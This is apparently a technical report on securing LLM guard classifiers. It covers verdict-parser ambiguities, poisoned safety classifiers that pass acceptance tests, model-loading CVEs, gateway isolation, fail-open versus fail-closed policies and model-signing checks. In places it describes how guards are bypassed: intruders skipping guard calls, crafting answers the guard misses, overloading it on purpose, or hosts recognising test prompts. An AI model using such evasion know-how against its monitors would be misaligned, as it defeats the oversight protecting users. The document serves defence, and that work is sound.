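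One of several parsers in NVIDIA's library, documented in *nemoguardrails.llm.output_parsers*, looks for keywords. It blocks a message if the guard model's reply contains "unsafe" or "yes" and allows it if the reply contains "safe" or "no". The documentation doesn't specify what happens when the reply is empty or has none of these words, or whether "no" has to be a separate word. If "no" also matches inside longer words, a refusal that begins "I cannot" might count as permission. An operator can check these cases in a few minutes by passing such replies to the function.

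Another NVIDIA parser reads verdicts from a guard that writes out its reasoning before its verdict. The parser's helper function returns "harmful" if it can't find the verdict. If a length limit cut off the verdict, this guard would block harmless messages, and users would soon report the problem. Under Mozilla.ai's rule, the same cut-off reply would usually pass. The documentation for NVIDIA's Llama Guard parser describes the result of a normal reply but not of a malformed one.

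The meaning of a word can also change from one guard to another. In NVIDIA's *Content Safety*, the prompt for Google's guard ShieldGemma requires "yes" for unsafe text and "no" for safe text. NVIDIA's keyword parser handles this correctly, but Mozilla.ai's Llama Guard parser would accept every "yes" as valid. A separate factual accuracy check in NVIDIA's library uses "yes" for an acceptable answer, so its code has to reverse the parser's result. A developer who reused the parser for a similar task but forgot to reverse the result would block good answers and allow bad ones.

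Some guards return structured data with named fields. NVIDIA's parser for its NemoGuard content-safety model reads the categories from a field called "Violated Categories", but NVIDIA's newer guard, *llama-3_1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3*, puts them in "Safety Categories". The newer guard also returns category names, such as "guns and illegal weapons", rather than the codes S1 to S23 used in its policy. The field with the verdict on the user's message kept its name, so an application that blocks every unsafe message would still work. An application that blocks a message only if the old field contains a certain code would let the message through.

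It is safer to accept only the exact replies that the guard should produce and to treat everything else as no verdict. If the application blocks messages that have no verdict, a bad update causes wrong blocking or a visible failure instead of letting messages through unnoticed. Harmless messages are also blocked whenever the guard gives a badly formatted reply. This is usually acceptable for a guard that protects against serious harm, because somebody will notice the blocked messages and repair the fault.

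### Faults that ordinary tests miss

Before using a new guard, an operator can run an acceptance test, which measures whether the guard is good enough on labelled examples. The test should send the examples through the whole application and check what reaches the user. Otherwise, it would miss the renumbered categories or a parser that accepts empty replies.

*Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that a safety classifier can look normal in ordinary tests and still miss a chosen class of inputs, so even a complete test may not reveal the failure. Suppose a test contains 1,000 harmful items and the guard would normally catch 930, including two from the chosen class. Missing those two lowers recall from 93.0 to 92.8 percent. An operator is unlikely to reject a guard over that difference, and the test may well contain no items from the chosen class.

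More test examples of the same kind would measure recall more precisely but wouldn't make the hidden fault easier to find. An operator is more likely to find it by testing the most dangerous subjects separately, with enough items in each to reveal a drop, and by writing some of the examples privately. But the operator still doesn't know which class of inputs the guard was made to miss. A good test result is therefore evidence of the guard's ordinary accuracy, not of the absence of tampering. To judge whether the guard has been tampered with, the operator also needs evidence of who trained it, on what data, and whether anyone has altered the files since.

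## What separate hosting protects and what it adds

A tampered repository can change a model's answers. It can also contain code that runs when the model is loaded and may take over the server. If the guard runs on the same server, an intruder can stop it, change its files or replace its verdicts. A guard on another machine can survive the takeover and keep screening the protected model's answers. This is the main benefit of separate hosting, but it is easily lost if the two servers share credentials or storage.

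### How a download becomes a running program

Serialisation means saving an object from a program's memory as a file. Pickle, Python's traditional serialisation format, stores instructions for rebuilding the object. These instructions can call almost any function on the machine, so opening a stranger's pickle file is about as risky as running a stranger's program. PyTorch saves models with pickle, but its weights_only setting limits what can be loaded to little more than arrays of numbers and simple values.

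Loading weights from a safetensors file does not run code from the file, because it contains only the numbers and a header that lists the name, type, shape and position of each array. The format cannot confirm that the numbers are the right ones. It also covers only the weights, while the repository's configuration and any custom code are in other files.

Custom code should run only if the operator has turned on trust_remote_code. An operator who loads safetensors weights and leaves this option off might reasonably expect that the download cannot run any code.

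Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, tested this sort of expectation on two other libraries. Keras is used to build neural networks, and Skops saves simpler models made with the scikit-learn library. Both describe a model's structure in JSON, a text format for data, and advertise protection against hidden code. The researchers found six previously unknown flaws that let a crafted file run code during loading. JSON contains no code, but the libraries used it to decide which functions to call, and their checks on those functions had gaps. The developers have since fixed all six flaws.

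With Hugging Face's permission, the researchers also uploaded an example of each attack to the hub, several weeks after the flaws became public. The hub's scanners labelled three of the six files "Unsafe" and two "Safe", and never finished scanning the sixth. The two "Safe" files were in the Skops format, which none of the scanners supported. The hub also labelled two harmless Keras models "Unsafe". An operator who sees a "Safe" label therefore doesn't know whether any scanner supported the file's format.

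Such labels may affect how careful people are. Digregorio and colleagues surveyed 53 people who had loaded or shared models. With Keras's "safe mode" off, 44 were concerned about code execution, and 8 were when it was on. The drop is large, though the sample was small and came partly from social media.

Few language-model guards use Keras or Skops, and the study leaves safetensors to future research, so it provides no evidence of a fault in that format. But it shows why an operator should also check what the loading software does with the other files.

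### The loading flaws of 2026

In 2026, researchers disclosed several ways a repository could run code even when the operator had left trust_remote_code off. The table lists four flaws with their numbers in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and their severity out of 10.

| Flaw | Severity | Conditions for exposure | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-44827 | 8.8 | The server loads a malicious repository with the default settings | Diffusers 0.38.0 |
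| CVE-2026-45804 | 7.5 | The server downloads a repository for the first time without a fixed revision, and the repository changes during the download | Diffusers 0.38.0 |
| CVE-2026-44513 | 8.8 | The server takes custom code from a second repository, or loads a local copy that contains custom code | Diffusers 0.38.0 |
| CVE-2026-4372 | 7.8 | The server loads a malicious configuration file and has the optional kernels package installed | Transformers 5.3.0 |

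Diffusers is Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio. A guard that reads only text doesn't need it, but an application that also produces pictures may have it on the same server. Zaban and Shani (2026), of the security company Zafran, published the details of the three Diffusers flaws in *FaceHugger* on July 27. They had reported two of the flaws to Hugging Face in March, and another researcher had reported the variants that make up the third.

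All three had the same cause. The library checked for custom code while downloading the repository, but loaded the code in a later step. Anything that skipped the download therefore also skipped the check, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-44513* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database. Version 0.38.0 moved the check to the step that loads the code. Hugging Face released that version around the start of May, so a server that was updated promptly was no longer exposed when the details appeared in July.

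The third flaw matters to operators who keep a private copy of a model to avoid depending on the hub. Before the fix, Diffusers loaded custom code from a local folder without any check, so the only protection was whatever inspection someone had done before saving the copy. Pinning a commit would have protected against the second flaw, because both parts of the download would have come from the same version. It would not have helped with the first if the pinned commit already contained the malicious file.

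Zaban and Shani also found a related weakness in Transformers that affects operators who have turned on trust_remote_code. In some cases, the library fetches the configuration from one commit and the code from a newer one. It prints a warning to pin a revision but runs the code anyway. Hugging Face's security team has acknowledged the flaw.

CVE-2026-4372 is more relevant to guards because Transformers is the usual library for text models. According to SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026), a malicious configuration file could make an ordinary loading command run an attacker's code without a warning. Pluto, the security company that found the flaw, says it affects versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x when the kernels package is installed. That package is optional but common on servers with graphics processors (Underhill, *Malicious Hugging Face Models Could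 Trigger Remote Code Execution*, 2026).

The official record, MITRE's *Arbitrary Remote Code Execution via `_attn_implementation_internal` Config Injection in huggingface/transformers* (2026), lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected. By either account, upgrading to 5.3.0, released on March 4, fixes the problem. Pluto estimates 232 million downloads of the vulnerable versions, but one server can account for many downloads, so this is not a count of victims. In MITRE's record, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lists no known exploitation as of May 26. Safetensors weights would not have protected users, because the fault was in how the library handled the configuration.

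vLLM had a similar fault. OSV's *CVE-2026-27893* (2026) records that versions from 0.10.1 up to but not including 0.18.0 allowed remote code for parts of two model types, NemotronVL and KimiK25, even if the operator had explicitly refused it. Red Hat (2026) classifies the fault as an incomplete fix of two earlier ones. Operators should still leave trust_remote_code off where they can, but these cases are a good reason to assume that a model server might be taken over and to limit what an intruder could reach from it.

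### Why enforcement needs its own machine

If code from a malicious repository takes over the protected model's server, it can also bypass the guard when the software that calls the guard runs on that server. It can skip the call or change the answer after the guard has approved it, even though the guard still works correctly on its own machine.

The operator therefore has to put this software on a gateway, a separate machine that all traffic between users and the protected model must pass through. The gateway sends every request and answer to the guard and acts on the verdict. The protected model's server should accept connections only from the gateway and have no other route to users.

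*AuthGuard-R* (2026) proposes the same arrangement for robots controlled by language models. Every command must pass through an authorisation program before it reaches the robot's motors. The paper warns that if this program crashes, the robot must not carry out the model's commands unchecked.

An intruder on the protected model's server can still write any answer, including one worded to get past the guard. The gateway ensures only that the guard checks the answer, so protection depends on the guard's recall. An operator cannot estimate that recall from ordinary traffic, because the intruder can search for answers the guard misses.

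A guard also cannot stop information from leaving the server by another route. According to SiliconANGLE, an intruder could have stolen cloud credentials, database passwords, source code and private datasets through CVE-2026-4372. Underhill recommends keeping long-lived credentials off servers that load models and restricting those servers' outbound connections. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, a security executive gives similar advice and also recommends segmentation, dividing a network so that an intruder in one part cannot easily reach another. If the model files come from the company's own storage, the server may not need internet access.

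If the guard's repository is malicious, separate hosting can also keep the protected model and its refusals intact. But the operator now has a second server that loads outside files and reads users' conversations. An intruder on that server could approve everything and copy every message the guard receives.

### What the two servers may still share

The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face shows that separate machines can be poorly isolated from each other. According to Zaban and Shani, controlling one machine gave the intruders the credentials to enter several internal clusters.

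Two model servers can have the same weakness. The table lists parts that they often share, with one way to reduce each risk.

| Shared part | How one fault can affect both models | A way to reduce the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Hub account and token | A stolen token with write access allows changes to the company's copies of both models | Read-only tokens on the servers, and separate accounts for uploading each model |
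| Download cache | Code on one server changes files that the other will load | Separate folders, with no write access from the other server |
| Deployment pipeline | Code in one model steals the keys for updating both servers | A test machine that holds no deployment keys |
| Container image | A tampered or outdated package runs on both servers | Separate images containing only what each model needs |
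| Gateway | A wrong setting turns off every check, or a crash stops all traffic | Review of each change, and an alarm if guard calls stop |
| Administrator | One stolen login or one mistake changes both servers | Separate accounts, and a second person's approval |
| Model family | Both models make similar errors or depend on the same flawed code | A guard built on a different base model |

The deployment pipeline, the set of programs that tests new software and installs it on servers, is probably the most dangerous route from the protected model to the guard. A team may load a new model there first to check that it starts, and the pipeline often holds credentials for every server it updates. Malicious code in the protected model could therefore reach the guard before the protected model has answered any users. Zaban and Shani warn that Diffusers runs inside such pipelines. Testing new models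 on an isolated machine without those credentials closes this route.

A shared download cache is easier to overlook. Weights are large, so a company might keep both models on one network drive that both servers use. If the protected model's server can write to that drive, an intruder there can alter the guard's weights, and the guard will load them at its next restart. Pinning may not reveal the change, because the software finds saved files by the name of the commit's folder, which doesn't change when a file inside it does.

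If both servers start from the same container image, which packages their software, anyone who tampers with that image compromises both. If the image merely contains an outdated version of Transformers, both servers are vulnerable, but an intruder can take over only a server that loads a malicious file, unless they can use credentials or storage to reach the other. An advantage of sharing the image is that a single update repairs both servers.

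A shared model family is a less serious problem because it does not give an intruder on one server access to the other. NVIDIA's complete sample configuration uses a Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion parameters to answer users and a guard called llama-3.1-nemoguard-8b-content-safety, whose name suggests it belongs to the same family. This is convenient because one serving program can run both models, but they may both handle the same texts poorly.

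An administrator with full access can disable both models however the network is arranged. Small teams may not be able to give each server its own administrator, but they can still require a second person to approve changes to the gateway. One wrong setting there would stop every check, even if both models were working correctly.

### New ways to lose a verdict

Putting the guard on its own server also creates failures that a guard inside the application would not have. The network between the gateway and the guard can go down. The guard's access key can expire, or someone can replace it on one side and forget the other. Either key problem makes the guard reject every call while its server runs normally, so a monitor that checks only whether the server responds would miss it.

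If replicas (copies of the guard behind one address) load different versions, they may give different verdicts on the same message, and a newer replica may return its verdict in a format that the gateway cannot read. Messages sent to that replica would then get no verdict, and the failures would appear random.

Overload is the most predictable failure. The guard must check at least two texts for every answered request, and more if the answer is streamed. With NVIDIA's default piece size of 200 tokens, a 1,000-token answer needs at least five output checks. If an operator adds servers for the protected model but not for the guard, the guard will reach its limit first.

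The gateway also needs a time limit for each check. A short timeout keeps the service fast but may cut off checks of long texts, so most missing verdicts would be for long requests and answers. A long timeout ties up connections when the guard is slow. Retrying a failed check often helps with a brief network fault, but it makes an overload worse.

These failures reduce the application's availability if it needs a verdict for every answer. If, for example, the guard and the protected model are each available 99.9 percent of the time and fail independently, both are available at the same time only 99.8 percent of the time. Downtime rises from about 1.4 to 2.9 minutes a day.

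### Failing open and failing closed

When the guard gives no usable verdict, the application can fail open and let the message through, or fail closed and block it. The table uses an illustrative service with one million requests a day, 0.1 percent of which get no verdict. It assumes that 1 percent of requests are harmful, that verdicts are missing at random, that requests without a verdict also get no output check, and that the protected model gives harmful answers to 60 percent of harmful requests (h = 0.60).

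| Daily result | Fail open | Fail closed |
|---|---|---|
| Requests without a verdict | 1,000 pass unscreened | 1,000 refused |
| Harmless requests among them | 990 answered | 990 refused |
| Harmful requests among them | 10 reach the protected model | 10 refused |
| Harmful answers to those requests | 6 | 0 |

On these assumptions, failing open does little damage. The service's other harmful requests, nearly 10,000 a day, would lead to about 6,000 harmful answers without a guard. A guard with 90 percent recall misses about 600 of these, so failing open adds 1 percent to the harmful answers users already receive. Failing closed would prevent 6 harmful answers by refusing 990 harmless requests, which might not seem worthwhile.

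That argument depends mostly on the assumption that verdicts go missing at random, which is often false. If the guard is down for a minute and a half, about 1,000 requests arrive at average traffic, and anyone who notices the outage can send harmful ones. Someone might also overload the guard on purpose. If all 1,000 unscreened requests were harmful, 600 harmful answers would reach users, doubling the daily total. A longer outage would leave the protected model unguarded for hours, possibly while the operator was relying on the guard to make up for a bad update.

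Failing closed lets anyone who can overload the guard shut down the whole service. The operator of a recipe chatbot may prefer a brief gap in screening to an outage. Refusing requests is usually less harmful than answering them unscreened if the chatbot could give dangerous medical or chemical instructions, or if its model came from an untested repository.

Products differ in how they handle a filter failure. Microsoft's *Content filtering* (October 2024 edition) describes a filter for the Azure OpenAI service that fails open. If the filter is down or too slow, the request completes without filtering. The reply has the normal success code and an error message in a separate field, so an application that checks only the code will show the unfiltered answer. Microsoft may have changed this since, so operators should check the version they use. An application can be stricter by withholding any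 reply that contains the error message.

PolicyGuard, a tool that screens programmers' prompts for confidential data before they reach an outside model, fails closed. According to *PolicyGuard* (2026), it blocks the prompt if the classifier exceeds a time limit (10 seconds by default), if the network or the login fails, or if the verdict is unreadable. Its developers reason that a leak cannot be undone, whereas a wrongly blocked prompt only inconveniences a programmer.

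The software company WSO2 offers a gateway that calls Microsoft's content-safety classifier and has separate error settings for requests and answers. These are useful when different servers check requests and answers. An operator could let a request through without a verdict, because the output check still follows, and block any answer without a verdict. If one guard server does both checks, an outage stops both, and letting requests through gains little because the gateway would block the answers anyway. NVIDIA's page on configuring models lists no setting for a missing verdict, so users of its library have to test what happens.

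If a guard fails halfway through a streamed answer, the user already has the first part, so failing closed can block only the rest. Microsoft's April 2026 filter documentation still describes a service that sends each segment of an answer as soon as that segment is complete.

Operators can soften either policy with a fallback, such as a second guard on a different server, but the fallback needs testing too. *KinyaMed* (2026) describes a system for sorting medical cases in Kinyarwanda, a language spoken in Rwanda. An earlier version searched for keywords whenever no model was available. In a test, this search caught only a small minority of critical cases and sent most of them to the routine queue with a confident message. The developers cannot reproduce the exact rates, but they removed the fallback, and the system now returns an error with instructions for staff to sort the case themselves.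 A keyword filter used in place of a guard could create the same false confidence.

A short list of harmless responses is safer because it doesn't depend on a classifier. AuthGuard-R blocks ordinary robot commands when its check fails, but can still permit a few pre-approved emergency actions, such as stopping or calling for help. A chatbot could show a fixed message with emergency telephone numbers while its guard model is unavailable, so that a person in danger doesn't see only an error message.

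An operator can find out which policy a deployment follows by disconnecting the guard in a test environment and sending a message the guard would normally block. The test is worth repeating with a wrong access key, a very slow guard and an empty reply, because different parts of the application's code may handle these failures.

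## Checking where files came from and what an endpoint is running

A gateway that blocks every answer that lacks a verdict still relies on the guard's verdicts, which come from files the operator probably did not make. Operators can run several checks on these files, but each has a narrow scope, so a file can pass one and fail another.

| Check | What a pass proves | What it leaves open | Who must be trusted |
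|---|---|---|---|
| File hash | The file is identical to the one behind the recorded hash | Who made the file, and whether it was sound | Whoever supplied the recorded hash |
| Signed commit | The holder of a certain key recorded this commit | What the files do | The developer, and whoever links the key to a name |
| Publisher's signature over the whole model | The files match those that a named publisher signed | Faults from before the signing | The publisher, and the service that confirms its identity |
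| Build attestation | A named party states which inputs and tools produced the file | Whether the statement is true, unless someone can repeat the build | The party that made the file |
| Malware scan | The scanner recognised no dangerous code | Code that the scanner cannot read, and harmful weights | The scanner's developers |
| Bill of materials | Somebody listed the model's components | Missing or wrong entries | Whoever wrote the list |

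All six need access to the files or their records. If another company runs the model, the operator may see only the model's replies and have to test those instead.

### Hashes and signed commits

A hash check compares a file's SHA-256 hash with one recorded earlier, so it is reliable only if the recorded hash is. Dhekne (2026) notes in *Modelstamp* that someone who can replace both a file and its recorded hash can make the two match. A hash copied from the hub today therefore gives no protection against an intruder who already controls the hub.

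Modelstamp is a small Python library that checks a saved model before a program loads it. The check has to come first because loading some formats runs code. When a developer saves a model, the library writes a companion file with the model's SHA-256 hash, the Python version and the versions of certain packages. Before the next load, it compares these records with the model file and the installed software, so it can catch a package update that a file hash alone would miss.

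Dhekne ran 14 tests with changed and unchanged packages. In all of them, the library reported changes relevant to the model and ignored the others. A reported change is a reason to test the model again, although the model may behave as before. The check took 0.032 seconds for a 10 MiB file and 3.334 seconds for a 1 GiB file. At that speed, checking 17.6 GB of files, a typical size for an eight-billion-parameter model, would take a little under a minute.

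The developer can also protect the companion file with a secret key shared with the operator, so that only someone who has the key can forge a valid companion file. Dhekne also confirmed that the library accepts an old model together with its old companion file, so someone could bring back a guard with a known fault. An operator can prevent this by keeping the expected hash somewhere the model server cannot change it.

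For large models, when the files are hashed affects how long delivery takes. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) measured this for Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many servers. Hashing the files as they arrived added less than 0.1 percent to the delivery time, while hashing them in a separate pass after the download added up to 53 percent.

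Kliukovkin has proposed that KServe, a platform for serving models on Kubernetes, compare hashes during the download and refuse to start a model if they differ. The proposal was still under review when the paper appeared. The check happens only at download, so it would miss later changes made by other programs that share the storage. If the model server restarts on its own, it reads the files again without a new check. Giving the server read-only access narrows this gap but does not stop the other programs from changing the files.

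A hash also doesn't identify who uploaded a file. Git controls who can upload, but a committer can enter any name. Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG* gives the example of a user who commits under Elon Musk's name and email address, and GitHub links the commit to Musk's profile. A developer can rule out such impersonation by signing commits with GPG, an encryption tool. The hub then marks the signed commits as verified.

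Signed commits would help against a stolen access token, because the thief could upload files but would not have the signing key. The operator would still have to notice that the signature was missing, and operators have had little reason to check because few repositories use signed commits. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found them in 132 of 63,182 model repositories, or 0.21 percent. The share may have risen since.

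Checking commit signatures without the website has also been difficult. According to an undated forum exchange, *Location of Public GPG Keys*, the hub had no common place for users' public keys, so git's verification command could give a different result from the website. Unless Hugging Face has since added such a place, an operator has to get the key from the developer or rely on the hub's mark.

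### Signing and verifying a whole model

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has published a format for signing all of a model's files together, described in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025). The signing program hashes every file, including the configuration, the tokenizer and the chat template, lists the hashes in a manifest, and signs the manifest with a private key. It saves the signature in a separate file, so the publisher doesn't have to repackage the model.

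Publishers can sign model files with an ordinary key pair, a company certificate, or Sigstore, which is a public system for signing software. With Sigstore's "keyless" method, the signer logs in through an identity provider, such as an employer's login service, and needs no long-lived key. According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025), this method relies on two services, Fulcio and Rekor. Fulcio issues a certificate that links the signer's identity to a public key, and Rekor keeps a public log of signatures.

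IBM publishes instructions for verifying its Granite models. Together with Red Hat's account, they give these steps:

1. The operator downloads the complete model and its signature file. IBM warns that nobody may have added, removed or changed a file in the folder.
2. The operator starts the verification program and enters the expected signer and identity provider. For Granite, these are a particular IBM email address and IBM's own login service.
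3. The program hashes the downloaded files and compares the results with the signed manifest.
4. It checks the signature against the public key in the certificate, and checks that Fulcio issued the certificate to the expected signer.
5. It confirms that Rekor recorded the signature.

The second step is the easiest to get wrong. Anyone can use Sigstore to sign a model under their own identity, so a lookalike repository could have a valid signature from a stranger. If the operator copied the expected signer from the lookalike's model card, verification would succeed. The operator has to get the signer's identity from outside the repository, such as from the publisher's website.

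The public log also makes it harder to give one customer a different model from everyone else. Google (2025) recommends Sigstore as the default partly because it believes the log rules out such attacks. A publisher, or a thief using the publisher's identity, could still sign two versions of a guard, but both signatures would appear in the log. The protection therefore seems to depend on somebody reading it.

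Signing every file is important for a guard because its template can change its policy. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through templates and other unsigned files, which works because many deployments sign only the weights. Signing the whole release and verifying it when the model is in use would prevent the attack, but the paper reports that this is rare on open hubs. Even a signature in the OpenSSF format covers only the files the publisher includes. An operator who keeps the guard's policy in the application's own prompts file, as in NVIDIA's integration, has to protect that file separately.

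Valid signatures on a parent guard and on an adapter do not show that anyone approved the two together. This matters because many deployments assemble models, adapters and prompt templates at runtime, as *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out. A company that adapts a guard could close this gap by testing the combination and signing a manifest of all its parts.

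In *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) argue for signing open models. They say attackers have already exploited some weaknesses in the open-model supply chain, and they explore Sigstore as a way for publishers to sign models and prove facts about the training data.

Meiklejohn and colleagues list eight points of attack between a model's source code and its user. Five arise before or during training:

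- an unauthorised change to the code
- a break-in at the code repository
- training from altered code
- a compromised software dependency
- a compromised training process

The other three are the upload of a modified model, a break-in at the hub, and the use of a compromised model. A signature made right after training can expose a later replacement at upload or on the hub, but not earlier tampering, because the publisher would unknowingly sign the faulty model. So Meiklejohn and colleagues call signing a first step that gives basic integrity.

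They also propose cryptographic proofs that certain data was or was not part of a model's training set. For a guard, such a proof could rule out a known set of poisoned examples, but the operator would still need to know which examples to check for.

### Which publishers sign, and who checks

Two large publishers of open models have committed to signing them. IBM announced that it signs every Granite 4.0 checkpoint on Hugging Face, and the June 2026 file list for *granite-4.1-8b*, from the next version, also includes a signature file, model.sig. NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC Catalog, a separate hub, since March 2025.

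Neither commitment necessarily covers the guard an operator wants to use. IBM's announcement was about Granite 4.0, so a user of its guard, Granite Guardian, has to look for a signature in the guard's own repository. NVIDIA's statement was about the copies in NGC, so an operator who downloads an NVIDIA guard from Hugging Face needs to check whether it comes with a signature. Two companies' practices are also weak evidence of how common signing is among publishers of open models.

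Signatures also have to be kept up to date. In the list for Granite 4.1, IBM last changed the description and the signature file about a month before the copy was made, while the weights were about two months old. This fits a signature that covers the whole folder and must be replaced even when only the description is corrected. IBM still calls model signing experimental and warns that updates could break it. Verification could therefore fail because of a software change or an extra file as well as tampering, so the operator should find out which before starting the guard.

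OpenSSF describes a prototype from Google's Kaggle that automatically signs each model during an ordinary upload. This would make signatures more common, but it would presumably also sign a model uploaded from a stolen account. A publisher who signs a model immediately after training, with an identity the hub does not control, gives users stronger evidence of where the model came from.

The operator should verify the signature rather than take the signature file's presence as proof. On Hugging Face's page for Granite 4.1, the word "verified" beside the latest commit refers to the commit's signature, not to model.sig. Kliukovkin also found that server-side enforcement is still manual. One exception is a tool in Red Hat's Trusted Artifact Signer that can verify model files before a program on Kubernetes starts. It checks only programs that an administrator has labelled, so an unlabelled guard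 would start unchecked.

### Converted copies and build attestations

A publisher's signature doesn't cover a compressed GGUF copy made by a volunteer. The volunteer can sign the copy, but *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) explains that the signature proves only who released it. A dishonest volunteer could sign a tampered copy just as easily.

A build attestation is meant to fill this gap with a signed statement of the inputs, tools and settings that produced a file. If the statement is detailed enough, an outsider can repeat the conversion and compare the two files bit by bit, without having to trust the volunteer's description. Software developers already do this on a large scale. In continuous tests, more than 96 percent of the packages in one version of Debian, a Linux operating system, come out identical when rebuilt.

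In August 2026, Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the hub's 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories. None recorded enough about the conversion to meet their standard, partly because the format has no field for the software environment used to make the file. Nineteen model cards did give the version of the conversion program. The result doesn't show that anyone tampered with the copies.

The researchers then tried to repeat the conversion for four repositories. Using only the model cards, they reproduced none of the files in a common 4-bit format. They added two missing details, a compiler setting and, for some models, the precision of each part of the network. With these, they matched seven of eight files on one type of processor and five of eight on another.

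The compiler setting affects rounding, so two conversions of the same guard can produce different files even without tampering. A mismatch alone therefore doesn't prove tampering. Liu and Tsai tested whether statistics could separate rounding differences from deliberate changes. Random changes to up to about 0.2 percent of the weights could escape detection, and a targeted change also escaped. A single compiler setting worked better. It gave identical files on all the machines they tested and raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by only 0.06 percent.

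Even an exact match proves only that the volunteer converted the weights as claimed. Any hidden fault in the original weights could carry over. Conversion can also use sample text to decide which weights need the most precision, and recording that text does not make it harmless. An operator who needs a compressed guard could avoid relying on the volunteer by verifying the publisher's signed weights and converting them in-house. The operator's own safety test would then cover any loss of accuracy from the compression.

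### What a malware flag means

Malware scanners check model files for dangerous code and can't detect whether a guard's weights return "safe" too often. Their warnings are also easy to misread. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 popular repositories created in the year to June 2026 and found that 929 (9.3 percent) still contained pickle-based files. Hugging Face had labelled 5,840 such files "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe".

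PickleScan, the scanner Hugging Face uses for pickle files, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 benign models (25.1 percent) in the researchers' tests. Their error rates apparently count all 21 "unsafe" files as benign. PickleScan flags benign models because it judges a file mainly by the names of the functions it uses. A function that an attacker would use to run a hidden program may also be one that an honest developer needs to rebuild a complicated model.

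Scanners also miss threats. ModelScan, another widely used tool, missed every example of one attack the researchers discovered. Their own scanner, DITTO, follows what a pickle file would do without running its dangerous steps. It caught all 92 malicious models in their test set and wrongly flagged 0.7 percent of the 959 benign ones. The test set includes the attack they designed DITTO to catch, so DITTO could do worse on unfamiliar attacks.

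*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026), a study from Adelaide University, examines what developers do with models that scanners have flagged. The researchers searched GitHub for the names of 16,977 flagged models from a database run by Protect AI and found 3,757 of them, or 22.1 percent, in at least one project. The names appeared 21,313 times in 5,040 repositories.

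Not every appearance means that someone deployed the model. The most common name belongs to a tiny model from Hugging Face that developers mainly use in automated software tests. Among ordinary models, the most common was lxyuan/distilbert-student, a small sentiment classifier. It appeared in 449 repositories, and developers had fine-tuned it into 24 other models, only four of which had moved to the safetensors format.

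The database covers code that runs during loading, hidden changes to a model's structure, and unsafe operations while the model is in use. Protect AI flagged the mood classifier because its pickle file can run code when a program loads it. A flag for an unsafe format shows that the operator would be taking an avoidable risk, but it doesn't establish that the model is malicious, although Nguyen and colleagues describe such models as confirmed malicious in one passage. If the publisher offers the same guard in safetensors, switching to that version removes this risk but doesn't settle whether the pickle file was malicious.

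Nguyen and colleagues also analysed how programs use flagged models. They took 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories, left out test files, and used software to find recurring code patterns around the model names. None of the patterns included a provenance check. In the simplest pattern, developers passed the name directly to a loading function, and some also turned on trust_remote_code in the same line.

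Like the audits of unpinned models, the study covers only public code, so it could miss companies that verify the files in their deployment pipelines before the program starts. Its method also finds only frequent patterns, so it could miss a few careful projects.

### What a bill of materials adds

A bill of materials for a model lists its components, such as the parent model, the training data and the software that runs it. It is mainly useful after somebody discovers a fault. An operator who learns that a parent model is unsafe can search the lists for every guard built on it, without inspecting each server.

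The lists depend on information that uploaders often leave out. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined the records of 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face and found that only 7.1 percent declared a training dataset and 29.6 percent named a base model. Some of the others had no base model to name because their developers trained them from scratch, but every trained model has training data, so a record that declares none is incomplete.

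Software can fill in some of the gaps. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, studied 317,133 language models and found that uploaders had left blank more than half of the entries for licences and for the method of adaptation. Their program infers missing entries from a model's configuration file and tags, and it identified the model type correctly in 97.7 percent of cases. An inferred entry can help an operator find guards that might share a fault, but it is a prediction and can't replace a record from the people who trained the model.

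### Testing a remote endpoint

If an operator runs the model server, a start script can verify the files and then load them from the same folder. With a rented endpoint, the operator can't check the files the host loads. The model name in the request and reply is only a label, so it doesn't show which files are in use. The host may have loaded a compressed copy to save memory, or updated the model without notice.

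#### Fixed test prompts

The simplest test compares the endpoint with its own past behaviour. The operator records the guard's verdicts on a fixed set of prompts during the acceptance test, then resends the same prompts at intervals. If a new version gives a different verdict on a share d of similar prompts, and the n prompts in the set are independent samples, the chance that at least one reveals the change is 1 − (1 − d)ⁿ. The shares in this table are illustrative.

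| Share of prompts with a different verdict | 30 prompts | 100 prompts | 300 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 96 percent | Over 99.9 percent | Over 99.9 percent |
| 1 percent | 26 percent | 63 percent | 95 percent |
| 0.1 percent | 3 percent | 10 percent | 26 percent |

A new model version is harder to detect if the host runs several replicas. Suppose the new version changes 10 percent of verdicts, but only one replica in ten runs it and requests reach the replicas at random. Only 1 percent of replies will then change, so the operator needs about 300 prompts to detect the new version as reliably as 30 would on a single server. Sending 300 short prompts a day costs a busy service almost nothing.

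A change to the guard shows up sooner on prompts where it is almost undecided, but small rounding differences between processors can also change its verdicts on those prompts. If the endpoint returns a score, the operator can compare scores instead of verdicts. A shift from 0.10 to 0.35 would be visible even though both scores count as safe under a threshold of 0.5.

Fixed test prompts are good at catching mistakes, but a dishonest host that recognised them could send them to the original model and other requests to a different one. Keeping the prompts private, changing some of them and mixing them with ordinary traffic makes them harder to recognise. The prompts would probably still miss a hidden fault that affects only a narrow class of requests.

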